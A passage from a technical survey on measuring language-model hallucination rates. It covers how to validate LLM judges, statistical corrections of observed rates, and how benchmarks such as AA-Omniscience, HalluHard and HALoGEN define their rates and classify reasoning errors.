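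Answer length also affects how well the judges do under the correct prompt. The generation limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. On the complete answers, the three best judges (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude) reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the second human's 0.83. On the truncated answers, they reached only 0.53 to 0.58, while the second human reached 0.75. Even among complete answers, these judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest and 18% to 19% of the longest. A judge validated on short answers may therefore be much less reliable on long ones.

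Testing a judge on a few easy cases is not enough either. All seven judges passed a check with six simple examples, including a correct answer with a true addition, but one of them, Llama-3-8B, missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinated answers under the same prompt.

### Showing the judge labelled examples

A judge can also learn the intended definition from examples. In FaithJudge, a method developed by Tamber and colleagues, the prompt contains a source article, other models' summaries of it, and the hallucinations that annotators marked and labelled in those summaries. The judge then labels a new summary of the same article. The examples show which mistakes models tend to make when summarising this article and how strictly the annotators treated them.

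FaithBench suits this method because it has ten labelled summaries of each article, so nine can serve as examples while the judge labels the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% this way. Without examples, its best score was 68.8%, which was also the best of any existing method that Tamber and colleagues tried. But Llama-3.1 8B scored about 61% with or without examples. The gains were smaller on another dataset, RAGTruth, at about 4 to 10 points depending on the task.

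The 84.0% balanced accuracy covers only summaries that people had labelled "consistent" or "unwanted". FaithJudge flagged 81% of the unwanted ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent ones. It also flagged 40% of the summaries whose additions were "benign", so its flags don't settle whether true additions count as hallucinations. When Tamber and colleagues also counted the benign and questionable summaries as hallucinated, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%.

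The method's main drawback is that every source needs labelled responses before the judge can use it. This is practical for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but not for monitoring a chatbot whose users bring new documents every day. The labelled responses also come from older models, and a newer model may make mistakes that none of them contain.

### When half the flags are wrong

Agreement on a benchmark says little about whether a user should believe a particular flag. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined this by reading every claim that their checker flagged. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answers into atomic claims and compared each claim with passages retrieved from the guidelines.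 The team used four retrieval setups and ran each three times, which produced 606 flags on the first pass:

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination, contradicting the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

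The checker often flagged the same claim in several runs. It flagged 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were true hallucinations. The system rewrote whatever the checker rejected, and this turned 15 of the 75 distinct claims it had wrongly rejected into errors.

To estimate what the checker missed, a practising internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The sample included every claim that a second judge had disputed, so Masimov and colleagues weighted the results and estimated a miss rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274 accepted.

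Together, these figures imply that the checker flagged only about 2% of sound claims. Half its flags were still false because sound claims outnumbered hallucinated ones by about 19 to 1. It also caught only about 39% of the hallucinations, with a plausible range of 23% to 75%. The misses and false flags nearly cancelled out, so the checker flagged 4.1% of claims when the estimated true rate was 4.9%. Its flag rate was therefore roughly right as an estimate of the overall rate, but only by luck, and half the effort spent correcting flagged claims would have been wasted.

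The human labels in this audit are also open to doubt. The internist confirmed the true hallucinations, but apparently not the 235 checker errors. GPT-5.4, the second judge, saw the same passages and agreed with the checker on 113 of those 235. The two models may share a weakness, or some of the labels may be wrong.

### Correcting an observed rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs in each direction, a formula can recover the true rate from the observed one. Epidemiologists know it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $\pi$ be the true hallucination rate and $p$ the share of answers the judge flags. The judge's sensitivity $s_e$ is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity $s_p$ is the share of sound answers that it passes. Flags come from hallucinated answers that the judge catches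 and sound ones that it wrongly flags:

$$p = s_e\,\pi + (1 - s_p)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 30% of answers. The estimated true rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, about 143 would be hallucinated. The judge would correctly flag 129 of them and wrongly flag 171 of the 857 sound answers, for a total of 300.

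The estimate is less precise than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance, where $n$ is the number of answers that the judge labels, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in the human-labelled sample. (They treat "correct" as the positive class, but the formula has the same form for hallucinations.)

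$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}}{(s_e + s_p - 1)^2}$$

Suppose the judge in the example labels 1,000 answers, and people check it by labelling another 200 chosen at random, of which about 29 are hallucinated. The 95% interval around the 14.3% estimate is then roughly 9 points either way, or about 6% to 23%. Counting hallucinations in the 200 human-labelled answers alone would give an interval of only about 5 points either way, so the judge and the correction make the estimate less precise here.

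Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

A safer method starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a version called PPI++:

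$$\hat\pi = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the hallucination rate that people found in the labelled sample, and the term in brackets is the judge's flag rate on the remaining answers minus its flag rate on that sample. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate. In the example, the interval would be about ±4 points. The labelled sample must resemble the remaining answers. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of estimate becomes biased if hallucinations are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the rest, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate does not, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

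### When the correction fails

The correction divides by $s_e + s_p - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore explicitly assumes that the judge beats random guessing. In practice, being slightly better than guessing isn't enough. GPT-5.4 with the support prompt had sensitivity 1 and specificity 0.02 on Mistral-7B's answers, which makes the divisor so small that one more flag among the 300 answers would raise the corrected rate by 16 points. The formula can also return impossible values. If the judge with specificity 0.80 flagged only 15% of answers, the estimated rate would be −7%.

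*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer-transaction agents, points out that a flag rate of zero from a judge with low sensitivity puts no useful limit on the true rate. It also warns against combining figures measured in different units. It offers its own corrected rates only as an illustration, because its sensitivity figure, about 0.2, is for kinds of defect, while its flag rate is for turns of conversation. Likewise, sensitivity measured on whole answers can't correct a rate for atomic claims.

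The most serious failure affects comparisons between models, because a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. In one run by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt wrongly flagged 6.5% of Gemma-2-9B's sound answers but 21.1% of Mistral-7B's. It flagged 53.3% of Mistral's answers overall, while the human flagged 51.0%. Correcting Mistral's rate using the judge's errors on Gemma's answers would have given 62.4%, increasing the error from about 2 points to 11.

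Fiedler shows that this can reverse a ranking. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one set of error rates for both models increased the estimated deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate error rates for each model, the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

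In that case, the divisor was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, which were clear warning signs. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the divisor for each model, with the difference between models and confidence intervals. But a shared correction can mislead even when this check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the difference between the models' divisors was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically level.

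Even for a single model, the correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on every kind of item. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. It lists this assumption as a limitation. For hallucinations, the assumption is doubtful whenever answers vary in length, since judges do worse on long ones.

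### A validation procedure

These failures suggest how an evaluator should check a judge before relying on its labels.

1. **Fix the definition.** Give the judge's prompt the same rules as the annotators' guide. High agreement among people who apply the support rule doesn't validate a judge that is supposed to measure factual correctness.

2. **Draw the sample from the outputs under test.** Choose answers at random from each model in the comparison, including long ones, and keep them separate from any used to tune the prompt. If flags are rare, it is sensible to include extra flagged answers, but their results then need weighting, as in the cardiology audit. Otherwise the estimates of sensitivity and specificity will be wrong.

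3. **Label enough of both kinds.** With 100 hallucinated answers, a sensitivity of 0.90 is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and with 100 sound ones, a specificity of 0.80 by about 8. If one answer in seven is hallucinated, finding 100 takes about 700 random answers. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels in total bring the interval's width below 10 points. But the estimated accuracy in that example is exactly zero, and cutting the interval off at zero makes it look narrower. Most evaluators should expect to need more.

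4. **Have two people label independently.** They shouldn't see the judge's labels. Report their first-round kappa next to the judge's, since a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

5. **Report errors by direction.** For each model, give the counts of false positives and false negatives, sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and kappa.

6. **Publish the raw rate next to any corrected one.** State which correction produced it and whether the models shared a set of error rates. If the judge is poor, or its errors differ much between models, use the human-labelled sample for the rate and make a weaker claim about the ranking.

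The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the judge, its prompt or the models under test change. A provider can update a judge without changing its name, so the report should give the judge's exact version and the date of the run.

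## Computing a hallucination rate for generated text

Once the outputs have labels, a hallucination rate takes one division. The labels supply the numerator. The denominator gets less attention, though it can decide which of two models comes out ahead. The usual choices depend on the task:

| Setting | Reference | Unit | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or answer from a document | The document | Whole output | Flagged outputs ÷ all outputs |
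| Short answer from memory | An answer key | Answer | Wrong answers ÷ all questions, attempted questions, or questions without a correct answer |
| Long-form text | An encyclopedia or the web | Atomic claim | Supported claims ÷ all claims, combined with a measure of how much the text covers |
| Answer with citations | The cited source | Cited claim | Claims that fail ÷ claims checked |

### Summaries and answers from a document

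Vectara's leaderboard uses the simplest formula, the share of summaries that Vectara's detector flags as unsupported by the source article. Every model summarizes the same articles using only the information in them. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, report a median article length of about 217 words. Vectara treats responses of five words or fewer as refusals and tracks them separately. Readers need both the hallucination rate and the refusal rate, since a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarize difficult articles.

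In May 2026, Ant Group's finix_s1_32b had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard at 1.8%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-5.4-nano and 6.1% for DeepSeek V3. The ranking of models with such similar rates is doubtful, because an open version of the detector averaged only 65.8% balanced accuracy on four sets of human-labelled summaries.

Google's FACTS Grounding is a harder test, with longer documents and more varied requests. Judges first reject responses that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. Tamber and colleagues describe a version with three judges from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), which limits the advantage a model might get from a judge in its own family.

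Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives grounding scores for three 2025 models: 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 failed on about 30% of requests, but some of those failures may be evasions, so this isn't a hallucination rate. It is consistent with the low figures on Vectara's leaderboard, where the documents are short and the task is always the same.

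### Short answers from memory

For short factual questions, the reference is an answer key and each answer is right, wrong or an abstention. A widely used set, SimpleQA, is now too easy for systems that can search the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, cite 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5-thinking with search, and about 3% of the answer key is probably wrong. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Google researchers, tests models without search. Its headline score is the harmonic mean of two shares, right answers among all questions and right answers among attempted ones. With $C$ right and $W$ wrong out of $N$ questions, that comes to

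$$F = \frac{2C}{N + C + W}$$

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took a different approach. Their test, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 questions. In October 2026, the firm replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GPT-5.6 Luna grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and models can't use tools. The hallucination rate is

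$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Correct answers don't appear in this formula at all. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, with no partial answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Abstained | 8 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 13% | 31% |
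| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 30% |
| SimpleQA Verified's score | 83% | 51% |
| Right minus wrong | 68 | 22 |

Model A looks better on every line except the AA-Omniscience rate, where it looks twice as bad. For someone who has just read an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, the relevant rate is the share of attempted questions answered wrongly, which is 13% for A and 31% for B. The AA-Omniscience rate is for a developer who wants to know how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer. Model A guesses in 12 of 20 such cases, and model B in 18 of 60.

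Model A closely resembles a current model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Fable first on accuracy, with 79% of questions right, and on net score, with 67. The net score appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, Fable gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, out of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate is around 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). The most accurate model on the test therefore has a high hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest, at 4%.

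However, a model can get a low rate without knowing much, by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third with 8%. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The formula does have one advantage, which is that adding easy questions can't lower a model's hallucination rate. If 30 of the 100 questions were so easy that both models got them right, removing them would raise A's wrong answers from 13% to 19% of attempts and B's from 31% to 64%, but the AA-Omniscience rates would stay at 60% and 30%. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, but it also added new ones and corrected others, so it warns against comparing scores across versions.

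Another flaw in the formula is that a model's hallucination rate can rise when its answers improve. Suppose model A replaces one of its abstentions with a correct answer. It now has 81 right, 12 wrong and 7 abstentions, and its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 63% because the denominator has shrunk from 20 to 19. This can lower its place in a ranking. In the firm's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, so model A's contribution would fall from 10.00 points to 9.94. Its net score would correctly rise from 68 to 69.

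The two models' rates are also hard to compare directly because they come from different sets of questions. A's rate is based on the 20 questions it failed and B's on the 60 it failed, and A's 20 are probably harder on average. It would be fairer to compare how often each model guessed on the questions both failed. Some wrong answers also aren't guesses, since a model may have learned a misconception and have no evidence against it.

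Readers miss these subtleties when they see only the rate. The first version of the test produced rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The test asks for no citations and allows no search, and an 86% rate doesn't mean that 86% of the answers were wrong. Yet from these rates, karozieminski concluded in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* that GPT-5.5 was the worst leading model for citation work. Evaluators should publish the four counts so that readers can compute any of these rates themselves.

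### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because of how researchers grade them. They also argue that training on large amounts of text leads to errors, even if the text contains none. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai et al. expect a model fresh from this training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

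Later training could teach the model to output "I don't know" in these cases. The second part of the argument is that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score even when $p$ is 1%, and developers who choose models by their benchmark scores will favour models that guess.

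Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and penalizing wrong answers to match. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero, but a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model scores highest on average by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. The SAT used the same idea until 2016, taking off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That corresponds to $t = 0.2$, the chance of guessing right at random.

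AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to $t = 0.5$ and gives model A 68 points and model B 22. At $t = 0.9$, A would get 80 − 12 × 9 = −28 and B would get 40 − 18 × 9 = −122. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, although it is unfair to apply a penalty that the models weren't given when they answered. A has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher than B at any penalty, and B's lower AA-Omniscience rate doesn't make it the safer model to ask.

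Every grading scheme has a threshold, and right-or-wrong grading sets it at zero, so the proposal is not unusual in requiring a choice of $t$, even if that choice seems arbitrary. An evaluator can also report scores at several thresholds, because trivia questions and questions about drug doses call for different ones.

It is also doubtful that models can estimate their confidence well enough to follow such a rule. Fan and colleagues put 350 short questions to several models and found that the models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Models may detect a complete lack of information about a topic more easily than insufficient information. This is a good reason to score abstention, since a test that ignores it would not reveal the weakness. But tests with invented names, like that of Bang and colleagues, may make models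 seem more likely to abstain on obscure facts than they are.

Critics also object, reasonably, that the rule allows only for answering or abstaining, while a helpful assistant might give its best guess and explain how unsure it is. One solution is to have the model state a probability with each answer and score the probability too, though a reader may not know how to use an answer like "1932, 70%".

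Finally, grading can't explain every hallucination. For *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) read 100 unsupported statements from article summaries by the better models in their test. In 83% of cases the model had garbled something in the article, and in 17% it had added something from outside. A model that has the article already has the information it needs, so rewarding "I don't know" would probably do little to prevent such errors.

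### Long-form text

FActScore measures only precision, the share of claims that are supported, so a model can raise it by writing less. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds a recall term. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $P$ the precision, and $K$ the number of supported claims that a reader would want. Then

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

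If readers want 40 claims, a biography with three claims, all correct, scores 14%, and one with 38 correct claims out of 40 scores 95%. If readers want only ten claims, the first biography scores 46% and the second 97%.

This corrects the bias towards short texts but creates one towards padding. Every supported claim, even a trivial one, raises recall until the text has $K$ of them, so a model can fill a biography with trivia and still omit what its subject is famous for. $K$ is also a guess about how many claims readers want. An evaluator who has a list of essential facts for each topic should measure recall against that list, although writing such lists takes much more work than choosing $K$.

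Wei and colleagues' test set, LongFact, has become easy too. According to Fan and colleagues, models in the GPT-5 family reach hallucination rates of around 1% on it without using the web. The web covers its topics thoroughly. SAFE, the checker usually used with LongFact, runs five Google searches per claim but uses only the snippets that Google returns, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is deep inside a document.

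### Answers with citations

Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard benchmark to remain difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model simulates the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Prompts in every area except programming include an instruction to cite sources.

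For the first three subjects, a program takes up to five claims from each response. The judge finds the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and asks two questions: does the source exist, and does it support the claim? A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination:

$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}$$

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so there the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and flags the whole response if it finds one. These are the rates without and then with web search, from February 2026:

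| | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search helped a great deal on research and medicine, but with search Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. The averages are hard to interpret because they combine three rates calculated per claim with one calculated per response.

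Search is much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing misused ones. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, the share of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two models search differently, with Claude citing more encyclopedic sources and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Many papers are PDFs, which the models can't open from a search result, so GPT-5.2 may often have cited papers it hadn't read.

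HalluHard's hallucination rate includes true claims with the wrong citation, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims were false. This partly explains how GPT-5 can score 71.8% when its family gets close to 1% on LongFact. HalluHard's questions also cover more obscure material. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of the decisions about content, so it probably marked some claims as hallucinated by mistake.

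The extraction step is also limited to claims that come with a reference, so a model could lower its rate by citing sources for safe claims and leaving doubtful ones uncited. An evaluator could address this by also reporting the share of factual claims without a citation.

Hallucination rates tend to rise in later turns in the subjects that require citations. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later, since each model's input includes its earlier answers and it builds on them. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower. A rate measured on single questions may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a long conversation.

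HALoGEN, the benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, covers nine tasks with 10,923 prompts and gives each task its own checker. An index of Python packages can show whether an imported package exists, for instance, and a database of papers can show whether a reference does. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the model responds and 0 if it refuses, and let $f(y)$ be the share of unsupported units in response $y$. HALoGEN then reports three numbers:

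- The *response ratio* is the average of $R(y)$ over all prompts.
- The *hallucination score* is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that the model responded to.
- The *utility score* gives each prompt $1 - f(y)$ if the model should respond and did, and 1 if it should refuse and did. Otherwise the prompt gets zero.

One task shows why a single score is not enough. The prompts ask about famous meetings between historical figures who were never alive at the same time, so any response that accepts the premise is a hallucination. All 14 models have a hallucination score of 100% on this task because the score excludes refusals. Their utility scores range from 13% for Alpaca 7B to 100% for GPT-4, which almost always refused.

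HALoGEN tested models that are now old, but its results show how much hallucination can vary by task. GPT-4's hallucination score was 4% for imported packages and 86% for yes-or-no questions that also required a justification, such as whether a number is prime. An average over tasks like these depends mostly on which tasks the evaluator included.

### What a rate leaves out

The more claims an output contains, the more likely it is to count as hallucinated under a rate per output. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a summary with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has about a 45% chance. A rate per claim would be 2% for both, which hides that the longer summary contains more errors on average. Sampling five claims per answer, as HalluHard does, holds the number of checked claims constant but doesn't reward a model for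 making more claims.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) shows that choosing a model by its hallucination rate alone can mean choosing the one that writes weaker essays. Without any examples or legal texts in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 got 236 of 681 mentions of laws and precedents wrong (35%), and GPT-4o got 12 of 103 wrong (12%). Each model wrote 21 essays, so o3 made about 32 mentions per essay and GPT-4o about five. o3 also made more correct mentions in total, 445 against 91. Legal experts gave o3 the higher average score, 29.8 out of 100 against 16.2, though both scores are poor and both models are old.

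**Omissions.** An answer can mislead by leaving something out. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, reports that several chatbots gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, even when rules differ between the four nations. Each statement in such an answer may match an official page, so the answer could pass a claim-by-claim check and still give a reader in Scotland the wrong rule. HALoGEN doesn't measure omissions either, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge. Alpaca 7B invented no packages in their programming task, but it often failed to write a useful program.

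Most hallucination rates count all errors equally, regardless of severity, but some projects grade errors by hand. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from simplified texts and found that 49 added something. About 94% of those additions introduced a new idea, so few were trivial. Grading by hand is slow, and the grades depend on how the text will be used, since an error that ruins a legal brief may not matter in a travel guide.

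Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, accounts for both omissions and severity. Work must meet every requirement on a list, and it gets no credit if it contains a "material" hallucination, meaning a serious one. This is closer to what a client would care about than any rate per claim. But a developer can't tell from a failing score whether the model invented a precedent or forgot a clause, and would still need to count hallucinations separately to fix the model.

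## Finding unsupported and irrelevant statements in a verifier's reasoning

A verifier's rationale is generated text, so an evaluator can split it into statements and calculate the share that the reference supports, as with a biography. The reference here is the claim being verified together with the supplied evidence.

In a broad sense, a verifier hallucinates when its rationale contains an unsupported or an irrelevant insertion. Suppose the only evidence is the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and a verifier produces these outputs:

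| Case | Claim | Rationale | Verdict | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | The bridge opened before 1930 | "It opened in 1923, so it opened before 1930." | Supported | Refuted |
| Sydney remark | The bridge opened before 1930 | "It opened in 1932, which is not before 1930. It is in Sydney." | Refuted | Refuted |
| Remembered city | The bridge is in Sydney | "This is the Sydney Harbour Bridge, so it is in Sydney." | Supported | Not enough information |

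The wrong year counts as an unsupported insertion, but it also contradicts the evidence. The verifier may have misread 1932 or recalled a wrong date from memory, and the rationale doesn't show which. An evaluator should count contradictions like this separately from additions that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, because a verifier that misstates its evidence needs a different fix from one that adds to it.

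The Sydney remark is both unsupported and irrelevant. It is true of the bridge we have in mind, and the verdict is right without it.

In the remembered city case, the rationale and the claim may both be true. But many bridges opened in 1932, and the evidence doesn't identify the one in the claim. A check against real-world facts would pass both the rationale and the verdict, even though the verifier didn't do its task.

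Two other faults can occur without any insertion, and looking up more facts would not fix them. The rationale "It opened in 1932, which is before 1930" copies the evidence correctly but then makes an invalid inference. The rationale "It opened in 1932, which is after 1930" contradicts its own verdict if that verdict is "supported", which is the same fault as in the Labor Day example.

### How researchers divide the errors

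In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to classify these errors. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo political claims from the PolitiHop dataset, along with the evidence and the correct label, and asked it to explain the label. One claim credits the comedian Jeff Foxworthy with a list of political jokes. The evidence attributes the list to Fritz Edmunds and mentions that Foxworthy is famous for his "redneck" jokes.

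The scheme has nine types of error. Six are intrinsic or extrinsic errors in one of three kinds of content: entities, events or noun phrases. In an extrinsic error, the explanation adds a new entity (Elon Musk), event (Foxworthy investigating who wrote the jokes) or modifier (a "mysterious" forum user). The other three types are incoherent reasoning, overgeneralization and irrelevant evidence. The example of overgeneralization is a sentence accusing Edmunds of spreading the rumour and blaming Foxworthy. The example of irrelevant evidence is the remark about the redneck jokes, which comes straight from the evidence, so a statement can be irrelevant even when it is supported.

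Human annotators checked 20 explanations from each of four methods. When the model simply wrote an explanation, 20% were error-free, and the 20 explanations contained 25 errors in total. When it reasoned step by step first, only 5% were error-free and the total rose to 42. When it revised its own work, 20% were error-free and the total was 32. Kim, Lee and colleagues propose a method in which two copies of a model debate the errors before another revises the text. With this method, 30% were error-free and the total was 17.

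Each of these percentages represents one to six explanations, too few to establish a ranking. The paper also describes 80% of the simple explanations as containing "hallucinated details", but that figure includes incoherent and irrelevant ones, and the paper doesn't break down its totals by type. Because the model received the correct label, the experiment tests how it justifies a verdict rather than how it reaches one.

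GPT-4 Turbo's labels could not replace those of the human annotators. It gave every method an average faithfulness score between 4.70 and 4.99 out of 5, and its scores correlated only weakly with the human judgements (a rank correlation of at most 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one published debate, both debaters objected to a sentence saying the claim suggests that Foxworthy wrote the list, even though the claim does suggest this.

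Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, sort errors by what someone would have to repair. For each run of a model, they record whether each of these failures is present, absent or unknown:

- *Unsupported premise*: the reasoning starts from something that the reference doesn't support.
- *Invalid inference*: a step doesn't follow from what came before.
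- *Reuse*: a later step depends on a confirmed error.
- *Inconsistency*: the answer contradicts the visible reasoning.
- *Policy failure*: the system breaks a rule fixed in advance, such as a requirement to check an answer before releasing it.

In one example, a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, then uses 29 in later products. The first step is an invalid inference and the later steps reuse its result, so correcting only the final number would leave the derivation wrong.

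The reuse field helps with the bridge. All three rationales contain an unsupported premise, so counting such premises doesn't distinguish them. But the wrong year and the remembered city both lead to a further conclusion, and the Sydney remark doesn't. The scheme has no field for relevance.

Two members of a laboratory independently applied the scheme to 48 reasoning traces, which had already been divided into 334 steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for reuse. Agreement was lowest on unsupported premises, the field closest to an unsupported insertion, even though the annotators didn't have to decide where each step began.

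Other schemes separate additions from contradictions. *EviGen* (2026), a system for writing clinical rationales, trains its checker on deliberately damaged text. It defines "hallucination" as adding a clinical claim absent from the patient's evidence, and "factual inaccuracy" as changing a date or number. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) also labels unsupported and conflicting steps separately.

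Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, do the same for models answering questions from supplied text. A step is faithful if every claim it introduces is either supported by that text or validly deduced from it. For questions about Wikipedia passages, unfaithful steps fall into four categories:

- *Groundedness violation*: an invention, outside knowledge, or an inference beyond the evidence.
- *Contradiction*: a statement that opposes the text.
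- *Confusion*: a real detail attached to the wrong thing.
- *Evidence neglect*: for example, a statement that information is missing when it is there.

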